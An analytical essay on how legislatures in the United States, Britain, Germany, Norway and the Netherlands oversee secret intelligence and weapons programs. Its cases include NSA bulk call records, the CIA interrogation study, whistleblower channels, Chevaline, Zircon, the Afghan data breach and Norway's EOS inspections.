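The NSA began collecting Americans' telephone records in bulk in 2001, as part of Stellar Wind. In May 2006 the surveillance court approved the collection under section 215 of the Patriot Act, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. That section let the government demand business records relevant to an investigation. The court accepted that nearly all call records were relevant because some of them might lead to a terrorist. Voters could hardly have guessed that interpretation from reading the statute.

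The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Analysts could start from a suspect's number and follow its contacts for three steps. If each number had 100 new contacts, a single search could reach about a million numbers.

Congress's intelligence and judiciary committees knew about the program. In December 2009 the Department of Justice (2009) sent the House committee a classified paper describing it and agreed that all members of Congress should have access. Both intelligence committees offered the paper to their colleagues before Congress renewed section 215 in February 2010.

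The executive branch sent an updated paper in February 2011 and again asked that every member be able to read it, according to the cover letter quoted in the Benton Institute's *Rep Amash*. Senators appear to have had access. But the House Intelligence Committee did not pass the paper on, so representatives first elected in 2010 voted on the 2011 renewal without seeing either version, as International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program* reported.

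The committee's spokesperson replied that informing members was a "top priority," according to Techdirt (2013), and its chairman had held classified briefings open to the whole House. Representative Justin Amash, a Michigan Republican elected in 2010, found such briefings of little use. He later joked that members who didn't know what the government was doing had to ask random questions, such as whether it had a moon base.

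The Congressional Research Service says that under the House Intelligence Committee's current rules, the chair decides whether a representative who is not on the committee may see its secrets, after consulting the senior minority member. The committee can allow partial access or just a briefing, and the executive branch can ask it to limit what nonmembers see.

### Hints and a false answer

Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, both Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to warn the public without revealing the program. Wyden told the Senate in May 2011 that when Americans learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". The two senators could not safely be more specific, so even voters who took the warning seriously could not tell what to object to. Congress renewed section 215 of the act for four years the same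 day.

On March 12, 2013, at a public hearing, Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered, "No, sir," and then, "Not wittingly." Wyden's office had sent him the question a day earlier. It later gave him a chance to correct the answer, but he did not correct it publicly until after the leak.

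Clapper could have offered to reply in closed session, even if a truthful public answer would have exposed a classified program. He later called his answer "clearly erroneous" and said he had been thinking of a different program. Senators who knew the answer was wrong could not say so in public without risking disclosure themselves, so the hearing left the public record less accurate than if Wyden had not asked.

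On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a court order, leaked by Snowden, that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records. Officials and the committees' leaders then confirmed the program's existence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks* (2013). In July Amash tried to cut off the program's funding and lost by 12 votes.

### What ended the bulk collection?

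The leak seems to have mattered most. Congress had renewed the law in 2010 and 2011, when its committees already knew about the program. In May 2014, less than a year after the leak, the House passed a bill to end the bulk collection. That version stalled in the Senate, but the USA Freedom Act became law on June 2, 2015. Under the act, the telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to get those connected to a particular suspect.

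The courts helped, but they needed the leak too. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to another surveillance program because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government was monitoring them. The leaked order gave Verizon customers that proof. On May 7, 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 had never authorized the bulk collection. The ruling put pressure on the Senate, but the House had voted to end the program a year earlier.

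Congress had also set section 215 to expire on June 1, 2015, so defenders of the program could not win by blocking new legislation, as they could have if the law had been permanent. Earlier expiry dates had made little difference because most voters and many members did not know what Congress was renewing.

PCLOB (2014) concluded that the statute did not authorize the program and rejected the government's argument that Congress had approved it by renewing the law. The board warned that treating renewal as approval would "undermine the public’s ability to know what the law is" (quoted in Techdirt). Two of its five members thought the program should continue until a replacement was ready.

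Secret objections appear to have succeeded once. Wyden and Udall said in July 2013 that they had spent much of 2011 pressing officials for evidence that a similar program, which collected email records, was useful, and that the officials could not provide it. The NSA shut the program down in 2011. The government said it did so for operational reasons, so the senators may have claimed too much credit. Without the Snowden leak, the public would probably not have heard of this case.

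### The study of CIA interrogation

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14–1 to investigate the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects after the September 11 attacks. Its staff examined more than six million pages of records and wrote a report of about 6,700 pages, which the committee approved in December 2012. The study cost about $40 million, largely because the CIA hired contractors to screen the documents before the committee's staff could see them.

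The report concluded that the CIA's methods, including waterboarding, were ineffective and far more brutal than the agency had admitted. It also found that the CIA had repeatedly misled Congress. Committee leaders first heard about the methods in September 2002, after interrogators had used them. The other members did not hear until four years later, on the day President Bush made the program public. The CIA disputed many of the findings. Most Republicans on the committee opposed the report and objected that it was written without interviews with the officers involved.

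Committee staff worked on computers that the CIA provided at one of its buildings. There they found an internal CIA review and took a copy back to the Senate. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, said the review supported some of the staff's conclusions. The CIA searched the committee's side of the network to find out how the staff had got the review, and one of the agency's lawyers asked the Justice Department to consider whether they had committed a crime.

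In a Senate speech in March 2014, Feinstein said the CIA had probably violated the Constitution. Brennan denied that the agency had spied on the committee, but in July its inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files, and Brennan apologized. The Justice Department prosecuted no one on either side, and a review board that Brennan appointed recommended no discipline.

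The committee voted in April 2014 to seek publication of the report's summary, and the White House let the CIA lead the review of what to remove. The committee and the administration argued for months, mainly over whether the summary could use false names for CIA officers so that readers could follow each officer's actions. Udall, who had lost his seat in November, said he would consider reading the report aloud under Gravel's protection. The committee released the summary, of about 500 pages, on December 9, weeks before Republicans took control of the Senate.

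The full report remained secret. In 2015 the committee's new Republican chairman, Richard Burr, asked the executive branch to return its copies. When the journalist Shawn Musgrave later sued for the report, the Senate authorized its lawyers to oppose the suit, according to the Congressional Record (2021). The study gave the public a far better account of the program than any closed hearing had, but President Obama had ended the program two months before the committee voted to begin its investigation.

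### How whistleblowers reach Congress

Employees who discover wrongdoing could, in principle, tell the intelligence committees what officials have left out. In 1998 the Senate voted 93–1 for a bill to encourage them to go directly to the committees. The Clinton administration objected that this would take control of secrets away from the president, and Congress settled for having employees report through the inspectors general.

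An employee can report an "urgent concern," meaning a serious problem with an intelligence activity, to the inspector general who covers all the agencies. The inspector general decides whether the concern meets the legal definition and, within 14 days, whether it appears credible. If it does, the director of national intelligence has seven days to send it to the committees. If the concern is urgent but does not appear credible, the employee may still go to Congress, but must first get the director's instructions on how to do so securely.

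The inspector general received seven such complaints between October 2025 and March 2026 and sent none to Congress, according to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026). He found that three did not meet the definition and two came from people the law did not cover. Another complainant withdrew, and one case remained open. These decisions may have been sound, but the report also describes "substantive delays" in getting information from the agencies and says that investigators must often request records from offices that the people under suspicion may run.

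A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, shows how the route can fail. In May 2025, an intelligence employee alleged that someone had restricted a highly classified report for political purposes and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. According to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*, the complaint concerned an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed a person close to President Trump.

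In June the acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, found that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true but could not tell whether they were credible. That month the employee asked for instructions on contacting Congress. Days later, Johnson decided the first allegation did not appear credible, though this did not affect the employee's right to go to the committees. Bertrand (2026) reported in *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* that Johnson's office asked for the instructions at least monthly.

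In February 2026, almost eight months after the request, the Gang of Eight read a heavily redacted copy, which they had to hand back. The employee's lawyer, Andrew Bakaj, offered to meet lawmakers, but Gabbard's general counsel warned that he or his client could face criminal charges if they mishandled secrets, according to Newsday. The general counsel also pointed out that the law sets no deadline for the director's instructions, according to Whistleblower Aid's *Response to February 7, 2026 Correspondence Received February 9, 2026* (2026), a letter from the employee's lawyers. The director can therefore delay a complaint for months when the inspector general cannot judge its credibility, even though such complaints most need a second reader.

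Gabbard said she had believed until December that the matter was closed, and had then acted quickly. The inspector general, by then Christopher Fox, attributed the delay partly to a government shutdown, staff turnover and the complaint's complicated classification. He also said he would probably not have considered the complaint urgent himself. Tom Cotton, the Senate committee's Republican chairman, thought it looked like an effort to undermine the president.

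The complaint may well have been weak, but the leaders could not check because Gabbard's office refused their request for an unredacted copy of the underlying intelligence report. The office cited executive privilege, the president's claim to keep some communications confidential. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), Warner and Jim Himes called this unprecedented and said that the employee still had no instructions on how to meet with the committees.

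### The executive's case

The executive branch has good reasons for wanting the final word on disclosure. An agency may know that a harmless-looking sentence could have come from only one informant, which a senator could not tell from reading it. Foreign governments and companies may share less if they think any legislator can publish what they provide. If each of the 535 members of Congress could decide alone, the least careful one could reveal a secret that all the others would have kept. Legislators can also disclose selectively, as the FBI accused the House committee of doing in 2018.

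These arguments are strongest against a lone member who releases documents. They apply much less to a vote under section 8, which gives the president time to explain the danger and allows disclosure only if a majority disagrees with him. They are weaker still as a reason to keep a complaint from the intelligence committees, whose members already handle other secrets.

The telephone records case is some evidence that officials overstate the need for secrecy. PCLOB found no case in which the program had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States, and the NSA abandoned the replacement program by 2019. But Snowden also gave journalists many documents about spying on foreign targets, so the modest harm from exposing this one program does not show that his leak as a whole did little harm.

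Officials can also punish suspected leaks by giving Congress less information. Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending lawmakers intelligence reports after the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and again after the capture of Maduro, according to two people cited in NDTV's *US Intelligence Sharing On Iran, Other Threats Slowed Under Trump* (2026). Her team had accused lawmakers of talking to the press. Even if some members had leaked, the pauses also withheld reports from members who had not.

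## How has the British Parliament overseen secret weapons and intelligence agencies?

British governments built an atomic bomb, upgraded a nuclear missile and started work on a spy satellite while telling Parliament little or nothing. No parliamentary committee oversaw the intelligence agencies until 1994. Today's committee sees far more than members of Parliament (MPs) once did, but the prime minister nominates its members and controls what it can publish.

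### The bomb and Chevaline

In January 1947 Clement Attlee, the Labour prime minister, and five other ministers decided that Britain would build an atomic bomb. Attlee did not consult his full Cabinet and left out two senior ministers who had objected to the cost. In May 1948 the minister of defence told a Labour MP, in reply to a question, that Britain was developing atomic weapons, but refused to say more. Winston Churchill, who led the opposition throughout this period, returned to power in 1951 and was surprised to find that Attlee's government had spent nearly £100 million on the bomb without Parliament's knowledge, according to Margaret Gowing's official history, *Independence and Deterrence* (1974). In the United States, the leaders of both parties had at least known that the government was spending money on an atomic bomb.

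Parliament waited longer to hear about Chevaline, a program to help the warheads on Britain's Polaris submarine missiles get past Soviet defenses. A Conservative government chose it in principle, and a Labour government approved the main funding in 1974, when the estimated cost was £240 million. Hansard (1982), the official record of debates, records a minister telling the House of Lords this history, but he could not say when Parliament had first learned of the program.

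On January 24, 1980, Francis Pym, the Conservative defense secretary, told the House of Commons that Chevaline would cost about £1 billion. A week later he refused to give yearly figures because they would indicate the project's timetable (Hansard, 1980). Development was almost complete by then, so MPs had little left to decide. The system entered service in summer 1982 (Hansard, 1983). For years, MPs had approved the money as part of a much larger item in the defense budget.

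The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending for the Commons, criticized the Chevaline program in a report from its 1981–82 session. Hansard (1984) records Robert Sheldon, then the committee's chairman, summarizing the case for MPs. In 1972, officials had expected Chevaline to cost £175 million. It eventually cost the equivalent of £530 million at 1972 prices, roughly three times the estimate, and was five years late. Sheldon said that even some Cabinet members had been completely unaware of it.

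Pym's reason for withholding the yearly figures may have been sound, but it does not explain hiding the project from Cabinet ministers. In its October 1974 manifesto, Labour had renounced any new generation of nuclear weapons, so secrecy also let its leaders avoid a fight with their party.

After the report, the Ministry of Defence agreed to tell the Public Accounts Committee about projects that would cost more than £100 million.

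### Zircon

Within a few years, the journalist Duncan Campbell found a project the committee had not heard about. While making a series for the BBC in 1986, he learned that the government was planning a satellite, codenamed Zircon, to intercept foreign communications. It would cost about £500 million, five times the threshold. Sheldon told Campbell that nobody had informed him of it.

The BBC withdrew the film in January 1987, citing national security, and Campbell published the story in the New Statesman magazine. Some MPs arranged to watch the film inside Parliament, but the Speaker of the Commons stopped them after a confidential briefing from the government. Police searched the offices of the magazine and BBC Scotland. The government cancelled the satellite later that year, reportedly because of its cost.

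Zircon was at an early stage, so the ministry might still have told the committee before spending most of the money. But the arrangement relied on officials to report their own projects, and the committee had no way to notice if they left one out.

This problem persists for nuclear weapons. In April 2024, the Public Accounts Committee warned in *New select committee proposed to provide scrutiny of highly confidential spending* that Parliament could neither see nor influence likely failures in nuclear and special forces projects, and asked for a new committee to examine these projects. According to UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending*, nuclear programs took £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18 percent of the defense budget, and the committee said that Parliament still could not see enough of this spending.

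### The Intelligence and Security Committee

Until 1992 the government did not officially admit that MI6, its foreign intelligence service, existed. A 1994 law created the Intelligence and Security Committee to examine the spending, administration and policy of MI6, the domestic service MI5 and the interception agency GCHQ. The prime minister appointed its members, and they reported to him.

The Justice and Security Act of 2013 made the Intelligence and Security Committee a committee of Parliament and strengthened its right to information. It has nine members from both houses. The prime minister nominates them after consulting the leader of the opposition, each house votes on its own nominees, and the members elect their chair. They see highly classified material and face prosecution if they disclose it.

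Ministers can still refuse to give the committee sensitive information. The committee may examine an operation only if the prime minister agrees that the operation is over and is of significant national interest, if the prime minister asks it to, or if the agency volunteers the information. American agencies, by contrast, must tell the congressional committees about significant operations they are planning.

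The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) describes several checks on the committee's reports before publication. Agencies ask the committee to remove passages and must explain what harm publishing them would do. If the committee rejects a request that an agency considers serious, the agency's head must argue the case in person. The prime minister then decides whether anything left in the report would damage the agencies' work, and the committee must remove anything that would. It marks each cut with asterisks so readers can see where text is missing.

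### What the committee missed about detainees

The committee's work on prisoners held after the September 11 attacks shows how much its findings depend on what it is allowed to see. In 2005 it reported that British intelligence staff had raised concerns about the treatment of detainees fewer than 15 times in more than 2,000 interviews. In 2007 it found no evidence that the agencies had been complicit in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of suspects between countries outside the normal legal process. A later court case brought by Binyam Mohamed, a British resident who had been held at Guantánamo Bay, revealed that MI5 had not given the committee all the relevant documents.

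The committee used its stronger powers to investigate again and obtained about 40,000 original documents. Its 2018 report identified 13 incidents in which British staff had witnessed mistreatment by others. It also identified 232 cases in which they had supplied questions or intelligence to foreign services after learning of or suspecting mistreatment. The committee did not find that the agencies had a deliberate policy of overlooking abuse.

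The 2013 reform therefore made a difference. But Prime Minister Theresa May's government would not let the committee question officers who had worked on these cases at the time, and the committee ended its inquiry early because it could not produce a complete account. Voters got the fuller story eight years after the period it covered.

### Waiting for the prime minister

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to Prime Minister Boris Johnson in October 2019. He had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved for the December election. He cleared it after winning, but there was no committee to publish it until Parliament appointed a new one in July 2020. The political scientist Andrew Defty (2020), in *Where is the Intelligence and Security Committee*, called the delay "unprecedentedly long" and thought it showed how much the executive constrains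 the committee.

Johnson wanted Chris Grayling, a former minister, to chair the committee. But Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won the post with opposition votes, and the government expelled him from the Conservative group in Parliament for several months. The committee published the report a week later. It found that the government had not sought evidence of Russian interference in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union.

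Elections have since caused another long gap. Between November 2019 and December 2024, Britain had no functioning committee for about 15 months in total. The second gap helped delay the publication of a report on Iran, which the committee had completed in November 2023. By convention the prime minister replies within ten days, and the Intelligence and Security Committee (2025) asked for an answer by April 6, 2025. The report appeared on July 10, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The Intelligence and Security Committee's *Press Notice* (2025) acknowledged that the report was based on evidence taken up to August 2023.

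### Nine staff

In its latest annual report, published in December 2025, the committee complains that it was at times unable to perform its legal duties. Its staff are civil servants employed by the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Since 2013 the committee has also overseen two units there. Both sides agreed then that the staff should move out of the department, but the move never happened, and the committee says that "continued interference" by the Cabinet Office undermined its work.

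In 2013 the government agreed that the committee should have about 15 staff and £1.84 million a year. By 2024–25 the Cabinet Office had cut this to nine staff and £1.425 million, while the two Cabinet Office units that the committee oversees had more than doubled in size.

Relative to what the agencies spend, the British committee has a larger budget than the House Intelligence Committee in Washington. In 2022–23 it received £1.635 million, and the main intelligence budget was £4.49 billion, so it had between 3 and 4 pence for every £100 in that budget. The House committee planned to spend a little over one cent per $100 in 2025. But a committee needs someone who understands signals interception however large the agency is, and the British committee says it cannot bring in technical experts at its current size. Its inquiry into cloud computing began in May 2021 and was still unfinished in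 March 2025.

The remit of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) is out of date. A 2013 agreement with the prime minister lists the organizations it oversees, but since 2018 governments have spread national security work across other departments. For example, the Investment Security Unit, which advises on the risks of foreign takeovers, moved into a part of the Cabinet Office that the ISC oversees. Yet the Commons business committee, which cannot routinely handle classified material, remained responsible for scrutinizing the unit.

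In April 2026, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) said in a written answer, *Intelligence and Security Committee*, that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the budget and staff the committee wanted and was reviewing the 2013 agreement. Any change to the agreement needs the prime minister's consent. The committee also wants a legally separate office, which would probably require Parliament to amend the 2013 act.

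In 2026 the committee also gained the unusual power to decide, in place of the prime minister, which passages to remove from a set of government papers for national security. The Commons had demanded the papers in February. They concerned the appointment of Peter Mandelson, who had been sacked as ambassador to Washington. By May the committee had ruled on 337 documents, and it accused the government of making other redactions "far too broadly", as Paul reported in *Redactions to Mandelson files 'too broad', says watchdog*. Catherine Little (2026), the Cabinet Office's top civil servant, wrote in November that the department was preparing more of the papers and might refer some to the committee. The government has therefore accepted that the committee can make such decisions responsibly, though only for one set of documents so far.

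### The Afghan data breach

In February 2022, a Ministry of Defence official emailed a spreadsheet to an outside contact without realizing that it held details of 18,700 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, according to UK Parliament's *Data security across government*. Many had worked with British forces and feared that the Taliban would kill them. The ministry discovered the breach in August 2023 and went to court to stop journalists from reporting it. The judge granted a superinjunction, which also barred anyone from revealing that the order existed.

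The government then set up a secret program to bring the people most at risk to Britain. Officials later estimated its cost at about £850 million. Parliament learned of the breach and the program only on July 15, 2025, when the court lifted the order.

The Intelligence and Security Committee did not know about the breach either, according to The Independent's *Intelligence committee demands to know why ministers kept them in the dark*. Its members wrote to ministers that there had been no grounds for withholding the information. The spreadsheet reportedly also contained details of British intelligence officers and special forces, which made the breach directly relevant to the committee's work.

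Conservative ministers did brief the opposition's defense spokesman, Labour's John Healey, in December 2023, and served him with the injunction at the same meeting. He became defense secretary after Labour won the election in July 2024 and kept the secret for another year, until a review he had ordered found that the danger to people on the list was lower than officials had feared. A new government had told Parliament about Chevaline, but this time a change of government made little immediate difference.

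The ministry had a strong reason for secrecy at first, because publicity might have sent the Taliban looking for the list. But it had little reason to keep the secret from nine cleared legislators who already handle information that could get informants killed. The ministry's top civil servant told MPs that spending public money in secret had been "deeply uncomfortable", according to the Public Accounts Committee, which blamed his minister for putting him in that position. The Commons Defence Committee concluded in July 2026 that the order had prevented proper scrutiny by Parliament and the media (Pajhwok Afghan News' *UK Defence Committee blames MoD for leak of 25000 Afghans data* (2026)).

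The Ministry of Defence said it had since improved its data protection and that it welcomed scrutiny "so we can learn more and be held to account", according to Civil Service World's *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (2026).

### When ministers sit in the legislature

British ministers are members of Parliament and usually command a majority in the Commons. They have to answer MPs' questions in person, which American cabinet secretaries do only at hearings. Some MPs and Lords have run secret programs as ministers, and several of them have later served on the Intelligence and Security Committee. These former ministers know how the agencies work, though they may have to examine policies they once supported.

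The same arrangement makes MPs less willing to challenge the government. A member of the majority party who wants to become a minister needs the prime minister's approval, and Lewis's expulsion showed that an MP who defies the prime minister can be removed from the party's group in Parliament. A US president cannot remove a senator from the party's group in the Senate. Voters can also give the other party control of Congress while the president stays in office, as they did in November 2026. In Britain, the majority in the Commons normally supports the government.

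| | British committee | Congressional intelligence committees |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 | About 45 |
| Who chooses them | Prime minister nominates, each house approves | Party leaders in each chamber |
| Staff | 9 allowed in 2024–25 | About 77 |
| Current operations | Usually excluded | Agencies must report significant ones |
| Disputes over publication | Prime minister decides | Full chamber can overrule the president |
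| Power over money | None | Authorize spending |

The most important difference is that the Commons approves spending in very large blocks and almost never refuses any, partly because losing a major budget vote could bring down the government. If MPs had discovered Chevaline in 1975, they could have embarrassed the government, but they could not easily have cut the program's funding without threatening the whole defense budget.

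Congress has also made little use of some of its powers. The full Senate has apparently never voted to publish a secret over a president's objection. Members of several parties supported the inquiry behind the British committee's 2018 report on detainees, while most Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee opposed its study of CIA interrogation. The British committee may find it easier to agree because it is small and has little power.

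### The government's defense

British governments argue that ministers are responsible for secret operations and answer to Parliament for them. If a committee supervised an operation while it was under way, it might share the blame for the result and find it harder to criticize afterwards. Besides the committee, a senior judge serving as commissioner checks how the agencies use their surveillance powers, and auditors examine their accounts. Keir Starmer (2025) welcomed the committee's "independent and important oversight" in *Intelligence and Security Committee Annual Report 2023 to 2025*, a statement he made as prime minister.

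Some of the secrecy is easy to defend. The government shows the committee separate budgets for the three main agencies but publishes only the combined figure, because the breakdown would help adversaries work out where each agency is concentrating its effort. Agency heads say the committee's work helps give them a "licence to operate", and they would probably tell it less if its members leaked.

The argument about ministers' responsibility works only if Parliament eventually learns what they did. Parliament learned about Chevaline and the Afghan breach after ministers had committed most of the money or made the main decisions. The commissioner can assess whether an interception was lawful, but not whether a satellite is worth £500 million. Cutting the committee's staff to nine did not protect any secrets.

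## Do other parliaments do better?

Norway and the Netherlands have some of the most thorough checks on whether intelligence agencies obey the law, because their overseers can search the agencies' computer systems. But these overseers are appointees rather than sitting legislators, and they do not assess whether a secret technology works or is worth its cost. Germany, Switzerland, Canada and Australia rely more on members of parliament. The German and Swiss overseers learned of major secrets years late, despite having strong legal rights.

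The table compares one oversight body in each country. Most of these countries also use courts, auditors or inspectors.

| | Who sits | Who appoints them | Current operations | Power to get evidence | Technical help | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Oversight Panel | Members of parliament | Parliament, by majority vote | Government must report important events | Files, visits and staff, with exceptions | A permanent commissioner with staff | Two-thirds vote, with secrets removed |
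| Norway: EOS Committee | Seven non-legislators | Parliament | May hear about them, but mostly reviews them afterwards | Searches most agency systems | A computer scientist among the members | Own reports, but agencies decide what is secret |
| Netherlands: CTIVD | Non-legislators | Government, from names parliament puts forward | Yes | Direct access; staff must answer | Specialists among 24 staff | Own reports, with secret parts kept back |
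| Switzerland: Control Delegation | Six members of parliament | Parliament's control committees | Yes | No secret may be withheld | Small staff; can hire investigators | Own reports, after the government comments |
| Canada: Committee of Parliamentarians | Members of both houses | Prime minister | A minister can block a review | Most files, with exceptions | Small staff | Prime minister can remove passages |
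| Australia: Joint Committee | Members of both houses | Each house, on government nominations | No | Cannot demand operational details | Small staff | Ministers check for secrets first |

### Germany and the search terms

The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, elects some of its members to a Parliamentary Oversight Panel that meets in secret. The government must tell the panel about the intelligence agencies' general work and about events of particular importance. A candidate needs the votes of a majority of all Bundestag members, so the larger parties can keep a smaller one out. In 2025 candidates from the far-right AfD and from the Left Party failed to get enough votes.

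In March 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the Bundestag began a special inquiry into American surveillance in Germany, with the support of every party. The inquiry soon turned to Germany's own foreign intelligence service, the BND. The BND filters intercepted traffic with "selectors", such as phone numbers and email addresses, and it had been using many that the NSA had supplied. Members of the inquiry wanted the NSA's list so they could see whether the BND had helped the Americans spy on Germany's allies.

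The government refused to hand over the list (Peters 2015, *Der Sonderermittler zum NSA-Untersuchungsausschuss*). Instead, it appointed a retired judge, Kurt Graulich, to read it. He examined nearly 40,000 NSA search terms that the BND had eventually rejected and found that many targeted European governments. In 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the government's refusal. An interview in Humanistische Union's *Zur Bedeutung des nationalen Schutzregimes für transnationale Kooperationen des BND* defends the refusal by arguing that the list belonged to a foreign partner and only that partner could release it. This is a serious argument, because the NSA might have stopped sharing information with Germany. But accepting it also allows an agency to avoid parliamentary scrutiny by working jointly with a foreign service.

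The BND had also been spying on allies on its own behalf. In mid-October 2015 its president and a senior official told the Oversight Panel that the agency had used its own search terms against targets linked to European Union and NATO countries. It had since switched most of them off. According to the panel's public account, the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Öffentliche Bewertung des Parlamentarischen Kontrollgremiums* (2016), the BND had been collecting the deactivated targets in a database since the summer of 2013, so it had begun to correct the problem more than two years before it told the panel.

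The panel then investigated carefully. Three of its members and a small team sorted through about 3,300 targets and marked the most sensitive ones. The targets included foreign government offices, embassies, EU institutions and private organizations. The members chose their own samples, and the BND had to show why and for how long it had targeted each one, and what intelligence it had obtained.

The Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium found that the BND had no uniform written rules for choosing such targets. BND staff had thought interception carried little risk of breaking the law, so they saw no need for them. The technical department seemed to have worked from individual instructions, some of them spoken. The government's list of intelligence priorities did not rule out spying on allied governments either. An overseer could have discovered all this in 2010 by asking for the written rules.

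The panel finished its secret report in February 2016 and published a shorter version that July. Publication required the votes of two-thirds of the members present, so a governing coalition with enough seats on the panel can block an embarrassing publication.

The Bundestag's inquiry, which ended in June 2017, confirmed that the BND had used improper search terms, both its own and the NSA's, but the parties disagreed about how serious this was. The opposition's dissent, *Gemeinsames Sondervotum der Fraktionen DIE LINKE. und BÜNDNIS 90/DIE GRÜNEN* (2017), has sections on files the government withheld, files it "found" late, and witnesses who had seen files before the inquiry received them.

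### A court orders better oversight

In 2016, the Bundestag passed a law on foreign surveillance by Germany's Federal Intelligence Service (BND), and journalists and civil rights groups challenged it. They argued that the BND could spy on German reporters through their colleagues abroad, according to PBS's *German court nixes law allowing foreign telecom monitoring*. On May 19, 2020, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the BND must respect the constitution's fundamental rights even when it monitors foreigners in other countries, and that the law violated the privacy of telecommunications and the freedom of the press (*In their current form, the Federal Intelligence Service’s powers to conduct surveillance*, 2020). The court gave the Bundestag until the end of 2021 to replace the law.

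The judges wanted a body independent of the BND, with its own staff and budget. They also said the BND must not withhold information from this body because of promises it had made to foreign partners, the problem that had defeated the Bundestag's inquiry. The resulting Independent Control Council started work in January 2022. Before the BND begins large-scale surveillance, former federal judges on the council examine whether it is lawful.

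The ruling did not ban such surveillance. Writing for a German hackers' association, erdgeist (2020) pointed out in *German Federal Constitutional Court demands more oversight on BND spying* that the BND could continue it under closer supervision. Germany's strongest reform thus came from a court, and it gave more work to judges than to legislators.

### How a Norwegian inspection works

Norway's parliament, the Storting, has handed most of this work to the EOS Committee, whose name comes from the Norwegian words for intelligence, surveillance and security. The Storting elects its seven members for terms of up to four years and may reappoint them once. According to the committee's *Annual report for 2025* (2026), members cannot sit in the Storting or have worked for the agencies they oversee. Five of the current members have backgrounds in different political parties, and the other two have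 legal and technical expertise. The committee still includes political insiders. The chair and her deputy are both former defense ministers, and the previous chair left in February 2025 to become minister of justice.

An inspection has two parts. Agency officials first brief the committee, mostly on topics it has chosen. The committee also asks them to raise anything they consider relevant to its work, such as mistakes they have found. Then the committee searches the agency's systems directly, without telling the agency what it is looking for. If the members find something odd, they can send written questions, request documents and interview employees. The agency can respond before the committee publishes any criticism.

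The committee carried out 18 inspections in 2025, opened 26 cases on its own initiative and received 38 complaints. It spent about 52 million kroner (roughly $5 million). Members do committee work about one day a week, so they depend heavily on their full-time secretariat.

One of its recent cases concerned email subject lines. Norwegian law lets the foreign intelligence service copy communications that cross the border by cable. With a court's permission, the service can store metadata, such as who sent a message and when, in bulk for up to 18 months. It may store the content of messages only for specific targets that a court has approved. An email's subject line is hard to classify because it travels with the address details but can reveal what the message is about, as "Results of your biopsy" does.

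On December 20, 2024, the committee asked the service how it made sure that its metadata store contained only metadata. The EOS Committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025) gives the rest of the chronology:

- In January 2025, the service switched off a software module that was storing subject lines.
- In April, its internal inspectors found two more modules that did the same.
- From May to August, the service kept storing data while it looked for other problems, and found that it was still collecting subject lines.
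- By early September, it had disabled the remaining functions, and in mid-September it deleted the whole dataset.

The committee concluded in October that the storage had been unlawful and that the service should have acted sooner. The head of the service, Vice-Admiral Nils Andreas Stensønes, accepted the criticism. He said that his staff had found the fault and that nobody had used the subject lines for intelligence. The discovery came within weeks of the committee's letter, which suggests that the committee's question prompted the search. Nobody knows how many subject lines the service stored, because it deleted them without counting.

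The committee was well placed to ask because one of its members, the computer scientist Olav Lysne, had led the expert group that proposed the cable system in 2016. That group had already classed subject lines as content. The service had bought software based on internet standards, under which a subject line is separate from the message. A legislator at a briefing would probably not have known that the law and the standards classified subject lines differently.

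### Where Norway's committee is weak

The EOS Committee has no right to see "particularly sensitive" information, which includes the names of human sources and some of the riskiest operations abroad. It also cannot give orders to an agency. In 2014 it told the police security service (PST) that it had no legal authority to collect information on airline passengers in a particular case. PST kept collecting such information, according to the EOS Committee's *Special report to the Storting on PST’s unlawful collection and storage*.

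The agencies also decide which facts are secret, so the committee's public reports can be hard to understand. Norway's public broadcaster used Snowden's documents to help reveal that the foreign intelligence service had long been storing data on Norwegians' communications. A commentator complained that the committee's 2016 report had offered only "cryptic hints" of this (NewsinEnglish.no).

In another case, the committee investigated how the service had recruited Frode Berg, a retired border inspector whom Russia jailed for spying. It recommended declassifying its report, believing this would not harm national security. The Storting refused by a slim majority, according to NewsinEnglish.no, which quoted a newspaper's view that the Storting's president was protecting her own party's government. An expert committee can therefore still need partisan legislators' approval to make its findings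 public.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch equivalent is the CTIVD, which oversees the country's civilian and military intelligence services. It has direct access to all relevant information and systems, and the services' employees must answer its questions, under oath if necessary. Its investigators often read a service's files and then ask staff to explain them. The CTIVD had 24 staff and a budget of about 4 million euros in 2025, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026). That is 12 staff per service, while the two congressional intelligence committees have about four per American agency.

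Another body, the TIB, decides in advance whether requests to use the most intrusive powers are lawful. The TIB says it assessed 4,445 requests in 2024 and more in 2025. The CTIVD then checks what the services do with the permission. The Dutch government plans to merge the two bodies.

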